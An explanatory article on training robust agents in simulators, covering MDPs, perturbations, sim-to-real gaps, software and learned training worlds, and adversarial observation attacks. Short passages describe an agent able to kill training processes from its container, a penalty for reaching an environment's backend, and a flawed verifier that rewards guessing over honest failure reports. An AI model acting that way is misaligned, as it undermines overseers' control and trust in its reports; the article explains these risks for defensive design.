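# Training robust agents in simulated worlds by perturbing states and actions

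## What an agent, a simulated world and robustness are

Robust reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains decision-making systems to keep working when conditions differ from those of their training. Most of the training happens in a simulator, a program that imitates a warehouse, a road or a customer-service desk. Engineers deliberately blur what the system observes, distort its commands before they reach the motors, or make the simulated floor more slippery. They hope that a system that has coped with many altered versions of the simulated world will also cope with the real one.

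*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for training in simulation, which are that real-world data are scarce and that a bad action in the real world can do intolerable damage. But no simulator copies reality exactly, and roboticists have studied this mismatch for years. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that language-model agents, which act by calling software tools, now face the same problem and that their developers are treating it as new.

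### Agents, policies and the Markov decision process

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Everything it interacts with is its environment. The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number, the reward, after each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Control engineers call the agent the "controller" and the environment the "plant," and they minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

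The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Da and colleagues write as (S, A, T, R, γ). Each symbol can be illustrated by a delivery robot that must carry a parcel across a building, either along a short ledge or by a longer, safe route.

- S, the state space, is the set of situations the environment can be in. For the robot these are its possible positions, together with "delivered" and "fallen".
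- A, the action space, is the set of moves open to the agent. The only choice that matters here is which route to take.
- T(s′ | s, a), the transition function, gives the probability that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. On the ledge, T contains a probability p that the robot slips and falls.
- R, the reward function, assigns the numbers. The robot gets +10 at the goal and pays 1 for every step. If it falls it loses 20 and the run ends.
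- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a reason to hurry.

The aim is to find a policy π that maximizes the expected return J(π), which is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over all possible runs. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. A designer can always meet this condition by including the relevant past in the state.

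An agent rarely sees the whole state. The partially observable version of the model, the POMDP, therefore adds a set O of possible observations and a function φ that produces an observation from each state. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes both models. A camera image of a door might come from many places in a building, and the right move differs in each. Researchers usually give the policy a memory of earlier observations to help it tell these places apart.

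### The ledge and the safe route

The robot's problem is small enough to solve by hand. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, even if the robot slips. The safe route takes 6 steps and never fails, so with no discounting (γ = 1) its return is 10 − 6 = 4. The ledge takes 2 steps and the robot can slip on either, so that route has three possible outcomes.

| Outcome on the ledge | Probability | Total reward |
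|---|---|---|
| Falls on the first step | p | −1 − 20 = −21 |
| Falls on the second step | (1 − p)p | −2 − 20 = −22 |
| Reaches the goal | (1 − p)² | −2 + 10 = 8 |

Multiplying each reward by its probability and adding gives

−21p − 22p(1 − p) + 8(1 − p)² = 8 − 59p + 30p².

On a perfectly dry ledge (p = 0) this comes to 8, which is 4 points better than the safe route. At p = 0.1 it comes to 8 − 5.9 + 0.3 = 2.4, so the safe route is better. The two routes tie where 30p² − 59p + 4 = 0, which happens at a slip probability of about 7%. A robot trained in a simulator without slipping would therefore learn to take the ledge, even though the safe route is better on any floor where the slip probability is above about 7%.

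The penalty of 1 per step is common. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses it in a maze to encourage the agent to find the shortest path. Here, it also encourages the agent to take the route along the ledge.

### What makes a world synthetic and constrained

A synthetic world is one whose rules someone wrote as a program. A researcher can run it again from the same starting point, change one number and compare the results. Often a single number, the random seed, determines a version of the world. In Procgen, a set of video games that Kirk and colleagues use as an example, each seed generates one level, and the standard test trains a policy on 200 levels and then scores it on the full range of levels.

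Such worlds are also constrained in ways that make learning practical. The rules are finite and fixed unless the designer changes them. The agent has a limited list of moves, or a limited range for each motor. A run stops at a terminal state such as "fallen", then the program resets the world and the agent tries again. A program can also check whether the agent has reached the goal. In the simplest case Murphy describes, the reward is 1 if the agent is in the goal state and 0 otherwise. When there are few states and actions, T and R fit into lookup tables, from which a computer can calculate the best policy exactly. The agent has to learn by trial when nobody knows the tables or when they would be too large to store.

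Most of these constraints do not hold in the real world. A robot that falls off a real ledge does not reappear at the start, and a customer who receives a wrong refund remembers it.

The phrase "constrained MDP" also has an older, different meaning, in which the constraint applies to the policy. Each step can incur a safety cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep its expected total cost under a set limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the phrase in this sense.

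### Perturbations

A perturbation is a deliberate change to some part of the environment, and the clearest way to sort perturbations is by the part of the MDP they change. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of training methods and tests, gives each kind its own formula. An observation perturbation replaces the true observation with a sample õ from a distribution O(· | s). An action perturbation replaces the chosen action a with a sample ã from A(· | s, a) before it takes effect. A transition perturbation changes the probabilities of the next state, and a reward perturbation changes the feedback. Liu and colleagues apply the same scheme to software agents, and the last column of the table below is based on their examples.

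| Part changed | Delivery robot | Language-model agent using tools |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Blur hides the edge of the ledge | Typing errors in the user's request |
| Action | The wheels turn less than commanded | A decoy tool with the same name as the right one |
| Transition | The slip probability rises from 0 to 0.1 | A tool call times out or returns incomplete data |
| Reward | A fall costs 5 instead of 20 | A tool carries a hidden fee |

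The list is not quite complete. Chen and colleagues also count delay and changes of scene, such as a moved goal, as separate sources. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds the starting state and the system that runs the policy, since storing a network's numbers at lower precision can change the policy's actions. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark of simulated piano-playing hands, uses a coarser division. It separates disturbances of the signals passing between agent and world from disturbances of the physical world, such as changes to gravity, friction and the hands' initial pose.

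An environment can be random without being perturbed. If the robot trains and then works on a ledge with p = 0.1, the environment has not changed, however often the robot falls. Wibowo and colleagues make the same point with obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The agent's view changes constantly while the transition function stays the same. Replacing the fixed rule with random moves would change the transition function.

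Perturbations can also mask one another. In another of their examples, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and observes its true side. The designer then lowers that probability to 0.3 and mirrors the camera. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time, so it can't detect the changes from its observations until it moves.

### Robustness and its neighbours

Robustness is how well a fixed policy keeps its performance under a stated set of perturbations. The set has to be stated because success against one disturbance is weak evidence of success against another. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy that uses camera images and written instructions to insert a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest settings they measured, it kept 95% of its normal performance under altered gravity but only 33% under image blur, so it would be misleading to call the policy simply robust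 or fragile. In their wider comparison, methods built for robustness beat standard ones on average, but the scores of both groups fell as the disturbances grew, and methods did not reliably do best against the disturbances they were designed for.

Generalization is the broader ability to do well in situations not seen in training, including new tasks. A delivery robot that can handle a wetter floor in the same building is robust, while one that can deliver in a building it has never entered generalizes. The distinction is partly a convention, and Kirk and colleagues treat worst-case robustness as a sub-problem of generalization. In their "zero-shot" setting, the policy gets no extra training in the test environments, and no data from them, before it is scored.

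Adaptation means using experience gathered after the change. A robot has adapted if it avoids the ledge because it sensed its wheels spinning in the corridor, but not if it cautiously takes the safe route every time. Adaptation doesn't have to involve retraining. Wibowo and colleagues count it as adaptation when a network with fixed weights infers the new conditions from its memory of recent steps, so a fixed policy can be robust because it adapts.

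Security concerns an opponent who wants the agent to fail. It is easy to confuse with robustness because the two share techniques. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains that many robust methods train the policy against an artificial adversary that is only a stand-in for sensor noise or worn motors. The designer limits what that adversary can do, but a real opponent need not keep within those limits and could, for example, pour oil on the ledge whenever the robot approaches. Good results against the artificial adversary are therefore weak evidence of how the agent would fare against a real one.

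### Average, worst case and tail

Suppose the ledge is dry (p = 0) on half of all days and wet (p = 0.1) on the other half, and the robot cannot tell which. Whether it should take the ledge depends on what its designer asks for.

| What the designer maximizes | Ledge | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both floors | 5.2 | 4 |
| Expected return on the worse floor | 2.4 | 4 |
| Average of the worst tenth of runs | −20 | 4 |

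The average objective weights each possible environment by how often it occurs, and it favours the ledge. Domain randomization optimizes this objective by drawing new environment parameters for each training run. The worst-case objective is to maximize a policy's performance in the environment where it does worst, and it favours the safe route. It is written max over π of min over P of J(π; P), where π is the policy and P ranges over an "uncertainty set" of possible transition functions.

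Even the worst-case score is an average over random outcomes. The figure of 2.4 on the wet floor averages many successful deliveries with falls in 19% of runs. Tail-risk objectives measure the bad runs specifically. The most common is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean outcome over the worst fraction α of runs. In this example, falls make up 9.5% of all runs on the ledge, so they account for nearly all of the worst tenth.

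This difference appears in trained systems. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms designed for safety on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per run. On one task, the algorithm CPO had an average cost of 19, which was within the budget, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. CPO also performed the task poorly, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

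Tail risk and worst-case robustness are closely related. CVaR equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the single worst outcome as α shrinks to 0. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that it also equals the average outcome when an adversary tampers with the transition probabilities but can raise the probability of any whole path by a factor of at most 1/α. In the ledge example, if the draw of the floor counts as the first random event of a run, an adversary with α = 0.1 can make each path up to ten times likelier. Falls on the first step then rise from 5% of runs to 50%, falls on the second rise from 4.5% to 45%, and the remaining 5% of runs succeed. The average is 0.5 × (−21) + 0.45 × (−22) + 0.05 × 8 = −20, the same figure as in the table. A designer who trains for the worst tenth of runs is therefore also training against a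 limited error in the simulator's probabilities.

### The sim-to-real gap

Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy as

G(policy) = score in simulation − score in reality,

with the same measure of performance on both sides. Liu and colleagues apply the identical formula to language-model agents. If the simulator has p = 0 and the real ledge has p = 0.1, the policy that takes the ledge has a gap of 8 − 2.4 = 5.6. The policy that takes the safe route has a gap of 0.

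A small gap does not prove that a policy is good. Kirk and colleagues raise this objection to the closely related generalization gap, which is the training score minus the test score. A policy that acts at random is likely to do equally badly in training and testing, so its gap will be about 0. An overly cautious policy can also have a small gap. If the two floors were swapped, so that the simulator had p = 0.1 and the real ledge were dry, the robot would learn the safe route and earn 4 points in both simulation and reality. Its gap would be 0, even though it could have earned 8 points in reality by taking the ledge.

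## How training worlds are built

A designer can perturb only what the simulated world contains. If a simulated building has no variable for how slippery the floor is, the designer cannot make the floor more slippery during training. How the world is built also limits how fast an agent can practise in it and how exactly a program can score the result.

### The six parts of an environment

Every training environment needs six parts. The table shows them for the delivery robot and for a simulated refund desk, where a language-model agent serves customers.

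| Part | Delivery robot | Refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state generator | Places the robot and the parcel | Fills a database with customers and orders, and writes a request |
| Observation interface | Supplies camera images and joint angles | Supplies the customer's messages and the tools' replies |
| Action interface | Accepts motor commands within fixed limits | Accepts calls to named tools and messages to the customer |
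| Transition engine | Computes motion and contact | Changes the database and produces the customer's next message |
| Verifier | Measures how far the parcel is from its goal | Compares the final database with the correct one |
| Reset | Returns a fallen robot to the start | Discards the changed database and loads a fresh copy |

The transition engine implements T from the Markov decision process, the verifier implements R, and the observation interface implements φ. A learning algorithm usually uses all three through two functions. "Reset" starts a run and returns the first observation. "Step" takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a signal for whether the run has ended. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes an open-source library that standardizes this interface. The standard makes many perturbations easy to add, because an engineer can blur each observation or alter each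 action with a small program placed between the agent and the environment, without changing either one.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides construction methods into symbolic methods, which use explicit rules such as code, and neural methods, which train a network to predict how the environment responds. By that division, physics simulators and executable software worlds are symbolic, while video world models and tools imitated by a network are neural.

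### Physics simulators

A physics simulator represents a robot as a set of rigid bodies connected by joints. Each body has a shape, a mass and a friction coefficient, and the state consists mainly of the bodies' positions and velocities. The program moves time forward in small steps. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* gives the loop for Newton, a simulator that NVIDIA founded with Google DeepMind and Disney Research:

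1. Clear the forces left over from the previous step.
2. Find out which bodies are touching.
3. Solve for the forces and compute the new positions and velocities.
4. Make the new state the current one.

In NVIDIA's example of a robot arm picking up a cube, a step covers 1/120 of a second and contains two substeps. Steps have to be short because a simple simulator checks for contact only once per step. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 1.7 centimetres in 1/120 of a second, so it could pass through a thin sheet of metal between checks.

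Engineers can also model contact in more or less detail. The simpler method reduces the contact between a gripper and a plug to a few points. The physics engine Newton can instead spread the pressure over a patch, which captures the friction that resists twisting. Skild AI, a robotics company, uses the patch method to train robots to insert connectors into racks of computer hardware.

A physics engine supplies only the transitions. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes an NVIDIA framework that adds the other parts of a training world. Its step function first clips and rescales the agent's action, then runs several physics steps, passing the action through a model of the motors each time. Next it checks whether the run has ended and computes the reward. Finally, it resets the copies of the world that have finished and computes the next observations. This order lets the verifier score a fall before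 the robot returns to its start.

Training needs far more practice than one simulated robot can provide, so Isaac Lab runs thousands of copies of a scene on a graphics processor (GPU). Physics and learning both run there, which avoids slow transfers to and from the computer's main processor. With 16,384 copies on eight GPUs, the framework ran more than 900,000 steps per second on a grasping task and more than 1.6 million on a drawer-opening task, including learning time. If each step simulated a sixtieth of a second, the drawer task would produce over seven hours of simulated practice per second of real time. Neither task used cameras, and rendering camera images usually takes more computation than the physics.

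An engineer can perturb almost every number in a simulated world. Isaac Lab can generate random terrain, swap a cup for a glass, change the lighting, add noise and drift to sensors, or delay motor commands by a set number of steps to imitate a slow connection. In the 2025 version, changing friction and mass was slower than changing positions and commands, because programs had to set friction and mass through the CPU but could change the others directly on the GPU. Developers can also replace the physics engine. Newton plugs into Isaac Lab while the task, observations and rewards stay the same, so a developer can test whether a policy depends on the quirks of one engine.

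The fixed rules make training fast and safe. They also let the verifier read the exact position of every object, which someone would have to estimate from sensors in a real warehouse. But they omit anything nobody modelled. For example, Isaac Lab's ray-based simulation of a rotating laser scanner takes all its readings at one instant, while a real scanner takes them one after another as the robot moves. NVIDIA says cables are among the hardest objects to simulate reliably, because they bend, touch themselves and change shape under force.

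### Executable software worlds

In an executable software world, the state is a database and ordinary code changes it. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a damaged lamp. The agent searches the orders, finds number 1182, reads the refund rules and calls a tool that marks the order as refunded. The verifier then compares the database with the correct final version, which won't match if the agent refunded the wrong order.

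Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, argue that real online services are too expensive for training at scale and that network delays can destabilize it. Their system, EnvFactory, uses language models to build replacements automatically:

1. A search agent looks for gaps in the existing collection of environments, finds documentation of real services that would fill them and specifies a set of tools.
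2. A code agent designs a database and writes a Python function for each tool.
3. A test agent checks that the tools match their specification, that they run, that they return the expected results and that they change the database correctly.
4. If a test fails, the code agent revises its work, until everything passes or the budget for revisions runs out.

The process took about three minutes of GPU time per environment and succeeded 92.9% of the time. It produced 85 environments with 842 tools, covering areas such as travel, finance and office work. Each environment can load its whole state from a stored scenario and save it again. The tools read the current time from the scenario instead of the real clock, and any randomness comes from a stored seed, so every rollout of a task can start from the same situation.

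The user simulator is a language model that plays the customer. Xu, Wang and colleagues limit it to facts a real customer could know, such as travel dates. Otherwise it might give the agent a hotel's internal ID, which the agent is supposed to look up. The simulator also has its own tools for actions that require the customer's authority or presence, such as resetting a password or restarting an engine.

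Scoring is harder than the refund example suggests. If a customer only asks a question, the correct final database is the same as the initial one, and an agent that did nothing would pass. But a strict comparison with one reference sequence of tool calls would punish an agent that made two independent searches in the other order. EnvFactory combines both checks:

R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length

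R_traj measures how well the agent's tool calls match the reference, R_state checks whether the final databases are equivalent, and P_length penalizes needlessly long sequences. Of the values of α tested, weighting R_traj and R_state equally (α = 0.5) worked best, and using either alone did worse.

Xu, Wang and colleagues first trained models to imitate example conversations and then applied reinforcement learning. The score of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, rose from 33.5% to 48.5% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of tool calling. The gains were uneven. The larger Qwen3-8B improved only from 32.3% to 33.7% on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated service desks. Its airline score rose from 32% to 44%, but its telecommunications score fell from 21.9% to 13.2%. Adding environments improved results on BFCL, though going from 75 to 85 environments helped less than going from 50 to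 75.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained the language model of that name on 21 environments, including mathematics, coding, safety and tool use. Each update used 256 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 4,096 rollouts. In a guide for developers, NVIDIA puts the total at about 1.2 million rollouts. Training on all the environments together gave stable gains, while training on only one severely lowered scores on other benchmarks.

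In a separate stage, the model repaired faults in software repositories. Each attempt ran in a container, a partly isolated workspace on a shared machine, and earned a reward only if the repaired code passed a set of tests. Because the containers shared the machine's processes, an agent could have stopped the training by typing a command to kill running programs. NVIDIA's engineers blocked such commands, and this limit on the action space protected both the training process and the task. They also perturbed the action interface by varying the format of the tools, and the model improved with all the formats they targeted.

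Verifiers have since become stricter about side effects. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a reward for tool use that normally equals c, the share of required criteria the agent met, minus a penalty for forbidden content. If the agent made even one unrequested change, the reward becomes 0.25c − 0.25, so an agent that met every criterion gets 0. An attempt to reach the environment's backend gets −0.25.

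Designers can perturb an executable world by editing the database, making a tool fail or having the simulated customer misremember an order number. Methods such as NoisyAgent and COVERT deliberately add disturbances when training tool-using agents. Keeping the world this limited makes runs repeatable and mistakes harmless, and it lets a program check the final state exactly. It also leaves out much of the surrounding business, which commercial simulated companies try to include. For example, EnvFactory gives each conversation its own isolated copy of the database, so a colleague never edits a record halfway through a task.

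### Learned simulators

In a learned simulator, a neural network predicts the next observation from the earlier ones and the agent's action, without written rules for how the world changes. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which appeared in August 2025, turns a text description into a world that a person or an agent can move around in. It generates 24 video frames per second and uses up to a minute of earlier frames, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Nobody has to build a 3D model or program the physics, and a user can perturb the world by typing one sentence, such as a request for rain.

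DeepMind announced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit, as The Indian Express reported in *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which a Gemini model split robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them in real time, with the aim of rehearsing a task before a robot tries it. Two minutes is short for training. DeepMind also acknowledges, according to news.at's *Genie 4*, that objects can change appearance in longer sessions or after several edits, and that complex physics and spatial accuracy remain research problems. Drift is a natural risk of the method because each frame builds on earlier frames, so errors accumulate.

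Learned simulators offer variety and safe practice of rare events, but they also lack a verifier that can score the agent exactly. Jackson (2025), in *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, quotes Google as stating that "Genie 3 is not aware of the agent's goal." A physics simulator can calculate that a parcel lies 4 centimetres from its target. A video world supplies only images, so a person or another model has to judge them, and the reward is only as reliable as that judgement.

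Language models can imitate software in a similar way. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SynthAgent, in which the tools contain no working code. One language model invents a task, roughly four tools for it and some forbidden acts, such as rebooting a server during a database repair. It then shortens the request and moves the important details into a private note for the simulated user, so the agent has to ask for them. During training, a smaller language model writes the replies of both the tools and the user.

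Such a simulator could answer the same question differently on each attempt. SynthAgent therefore keeps a record of tool calls and replies for every task. If a new call means the same as an old one, the simulator repeats the old reply. Otherwise, it generates a new reply and adds it to the record. Each record averaged about 30 entries after training, few enough to include in full in the simulator's instructions. A language model acting as judge then gives the agent credit for reaching subgoals and asking necessary questions, but scores it 0 if it did anything forbidden.

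Lyu and colleagues generated 15,096 tasks in this way. After training on them and about 4,000 mathematics and search problems, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 15.0% to 34.5% on the airline part of τ²-bench and from 32.5% to 57.2% on the retail part. τ²-bench runs working tools and checks the final state, so skills learned with simulated tools carried over to executable ones. Most of the gain seems to have come from withholding information from the agent at the start. When the researchers gave it full instructions from the start, the airline score reached only 22.0%, the same as after training on the mathematics and search problems alone. Using a much larger model to simulate the tools brought no improvement.

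These results weaken Xu, Wang and colleagues' argument that imitated tools generalize poorly because language models hallucinate, or state invented things as fact. They do not show that imitation beats executable code, because the two groups tested with different simulated users. Even before training, Qwen3-8B scored 43% on retail in one study and 32.5% in the other.

### Why a perturbed task must stay solvable

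A perturbation can make a task impossible, or change its correct answer while the verifier still checks for the old one. In the refund desk example, small changes can have very different effects.

| Perturbation | Can the agent still issue the refund? | Correct final state |
|---|---|---|
| The search tool fails once | Yes, by trying again | Order 1182 refunded |
| The customer gives a wrong order number | Yes, if the agent can search by name | Order 1182 refunded |
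| The refund period shrinks from 30 days to 14, and the lamp arrived 20 days ago | No, the rules forbid it | No refund |
| The search tool fails on every call | No | No refund, and a report to a human |

In the last two cases the task is still solvable if the verifier accepts a refusal or a report as success. An outdated answer key can make the task impossible. EnvFactory and SynthAgent both use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same task. Li and colleagues give the weight of an attempt with reward r as (r − μ)/σ, where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all 16 attempts at an impossible task earn 0, every weight is 0 and the agent learns nothing from them.

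Now suppose that the search tool always fails but the verifier still requires a refund on order 1182. In fifteen attempts, the agent reports the failure and earns 0. In one, it guesses an order number, happens to pick 1182 and earns 1. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the guess gets a weight of about +3.9 and each honest report about −0.26. Training then pushes the agent strongly towards guessing.

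EnvFactory generates tasks from chains of tools in which every required input comes either from the user or from the output of an earlier tool. For example, booking a hotel requires an internal hotel number that customers don't know, so EnvFactory first adds a tool that lists hotels. It searches at most three levels back, so it can miss a dependency. Language-model agents then attempt each task several times in the environment, and EnvFactory keeps the best solution as its reference. It also marks details that don't matter, such as the maximum number of search results, so that the verifier ignores them. The reference can still contain errors, because it is the best of a language model's own attempts.

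SynthAgent discards a task if its strong teacher model leaves too many steps undone. This removes broken tasks, but probably also some that are merely too hard for the teacher. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA dropped tasks that the model already solved consistently. NVIDIA's guide advises developers to run the reward function on 50 to 100 outputs and inspect the scores by hand before training.

In an executable world, developers can also check a task by replaying a known solution after the perturbation. If the replay reaches a correct final state, the task is still solvable. A failed replay doesn't prove that the task is unsolvable, since another solution may exist.

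### When a simulator invents a reply

Suppose the agent looks up order 1182, and a language model imitating the tool returns a plausible but made-up delivery date of March 12 for the lamp. This could be a perturbation or an error, depending on what else the world contains.

If nothing else fixes the date, the reply cannot be false, because no earlier fact contradicts it. The simulator has generated part of the initial state when the agent asked for it, and SynthAgent's record keeps the date for later attempts. The reply becomes an error if another tool gives March 2, or if the judge's criteria require the refund period to have expired. In that case, an agent that reasonably relied on the reply loses reward for a sound decision. The record makes such conflicts less likely, since the simulator has access to its earlier replies, but no program checks that two tools agree.

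A designer can produce the same false reply on purpose. In an executable world, the database holds March 2, and a small program changes the date to March 12 before it reaches the agent. This is an observation perturbation, because the true state is unchanged and the verifier still scores against it. If a courier's tracking tool shows the right date, the task can teach the agent to check one source against another. A false reply is therefore a useful perturbation only if it is deliberate, the world keeps the true value, the verifier uses that value, and the agent can still succeed.

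Uncontrolled made-up replies do more harm than ordinary noise in the observations. Lyu and colleagues point out that if the same call gets different replies, the same action can succeed once and fail the next time. The training updates for that action then vary in size and may even point in opposite directions. Physics simulators also have errors, such as letting bodies pass through each other, that agents can learn to exploit.

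A training world can be useful without resembling its target, which is one good argument for tolerating false responses. In *Learning Synthetic Environments for Reinforcement Learning with Evolution Strategies*, Ferreira, Nierhoff and Hutter (2021) trained a neural network to act as the environment for CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, without requiring it to copy the real task. They made random changes to the network, trained a new agent in each version, scored the agents on the real task and adjusted the network towards the versions whose agents scored best. Agents then learned in these artificial worlds with about 60% fewer steps, although the worlds worked less well for a different kind of learning algorithm. Training the network also required many runs of the real task.

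That method kept distortions because agents trained with them did well on the real task. When a language model imitating a tool accidentally makes something up, nobody has tested the invention in this way before it reaches the agent. EnvFactory also depends on a language model, but that model makes most of its mistakes while writing code, where tests can find them before training begins. A model that imitates tools can make new mistakes during any rollout.

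## Perturbing what the agent observes

Researchers use "state perturbation" for two different changes. Either the agent receives a false observation while the world stays the same, or the world changes and the agent observes it correctly. Designers need to know which one a training method addresses, because the two changes can require opposite actions from the agent.

### A false observation and a changed state

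Suppose a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk and its camera image shows nobody on it. The car should drive on if the pedestrian who was there has walked away, but brake if an attacker has erased the pedestrian from the image. A policy that uses only the current image has to act the same way in both cases. To tell them apart, it needs more information, such as earlier images or a second sensor. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that erases a pedestrian in this way in a driving simulator.

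The erased pedestrian is an observation perturbation, so the next state and the reward still depend on the true state. Ordinary sensor error is another example, since a wrong GPS reading does not change where the car is. Differences between simulated and real cameras and typos in a request to a language model are also observation perturbations. Perturbing the state, by contrast, changes s itself and therefore the states and rewards that follow.

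An agent should mostly ignore small errors in its observations, but it usually has to respond to real changes in the world. A method that teaches it to ignore those errors may therefore do little to help it respond to changes.

### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard model of false observations, the state-adversarial MDP. It adds an adversary to the ordinary MDP. When the true state is s, the adversary picks a state ŝ from a set B(s) and shows it to the agent. For the delivery robot, B(s) might contain every position within 2 centimetres of the true one. The robot then chooses its action as if it were at ŝ, but its chance of slipping depends on where it really is.

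For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the worst adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Only π uses the false state ŝ, while T and R use the true one. In a small world, a computer can solve the equation by repetition:

1. Set the value of every state to 0.
2. For each state, try every allowed false observation, calculate the expected return from the policy's response, and keep the lowest result as the new value.
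3. Repeat step 2 until the values stop changing.

Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of γ. The method works because the agent's policy is fixed, which makes it part of the adversary's environment. The adversary therefore faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are false observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

Finding the best policy is harder, as a small example from the same paper shows. Three states form a ring, and the agent can either stay or move on to the next state. It earns 1 for leaving S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. With accurate observations, the best policy moves on from S1 and stays in the other two. It earns 1 on every step, so with γ = 0.99 its discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

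Now the adversary can show any state in place of any other. In S1 it shows S2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In S2 and S3 it shows S1, so the agent moves on and earns nothing. The procedure above finds this attack in one round, because every state has a false observation that yields 0.

| Policy | Value from S1 | Value from S2 | Value from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy, accurate observations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
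| The same policy, worst adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin on every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The adversary cannot affect the last three policies because they ignore what they observe. But none of them is best from every state, and neither is any other memoryless policy. To earn 100 from S2 and S3, a policy must always stay there, whatever state the adversary shows it, including S1. So it must also stay when it really is in S1, where it earns 0 while the coin-tossing policy earns 50.

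This result depends on requiring one policy to be best from every state. If the designer fixes how often runs start in each state, some memoryless policy has the highest average worst-case value. Memory can also remove the conflict. If every run starts in S1, an agent that can count its own steps moves to S2 on its first step and stays there, earning the full 100 without using its observations.

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead restrict the adversary to false observations that leave the best action unchanged. They prove that the ordinary optimal policy is then also optimal under attack. The ring and the erased pedestrian both break this condition. In the ring, this is because S1 and S2 require different actions. They argue that such exceptions are very rare in complex tasks, but their experimental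 support comes from attacks that make small numerical changes to the input, which is weak evidence about attacks that remove whole objects.

### Keeping actions stable

One family of defences trains the policy to act almost the same way across B(s). Zhang and colleagues (2020) justify it with a bound on how much value the worst adversary can take away:

largest loss ≤ α × largest change in the action distribution, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × largest possible reward.

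They measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. The bound is very loose. In the ring, α is 19,802, although no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore useful only if the distance is less than about 0.005. It gives a reason to keep actions stable, but it is rarely a practical guarantee.

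In practice, training adds a penalty called a regularizer. For a robot whose policy sends each motor i a command with mean μᵢ and random spread σᵢ, the penalty at each visited state is

½ × max over ŝ in B(s) of Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ².

The program looks for the allowed false observation that changes the commands most, then adjusts the network to shrink that change. It can search with noisy gradient steps or calculate an upper bound on the change. For agents that choose from a short list of actions, the penalty instead keeps the same action ranked first.

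The 2020 experiments used simulated walking robots and Atari video games. The perturbation size ε is the most the adversary could change any one number in the rescaled observation. Each "attacked" score for a robot is the lowest of its average scores under five kinds of attack.

| Task | ε | Standard: clean / attacked | Regularized: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
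| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| Pong | 1/255 | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 1/255 | 34 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,308 / 56 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

Simply attacking the agent during half of its training steps worked badly, cutting the clean score on Hopper to 174. The regularizer preserved or improved clean scores on the robots and lowered them slightly on two of the games.

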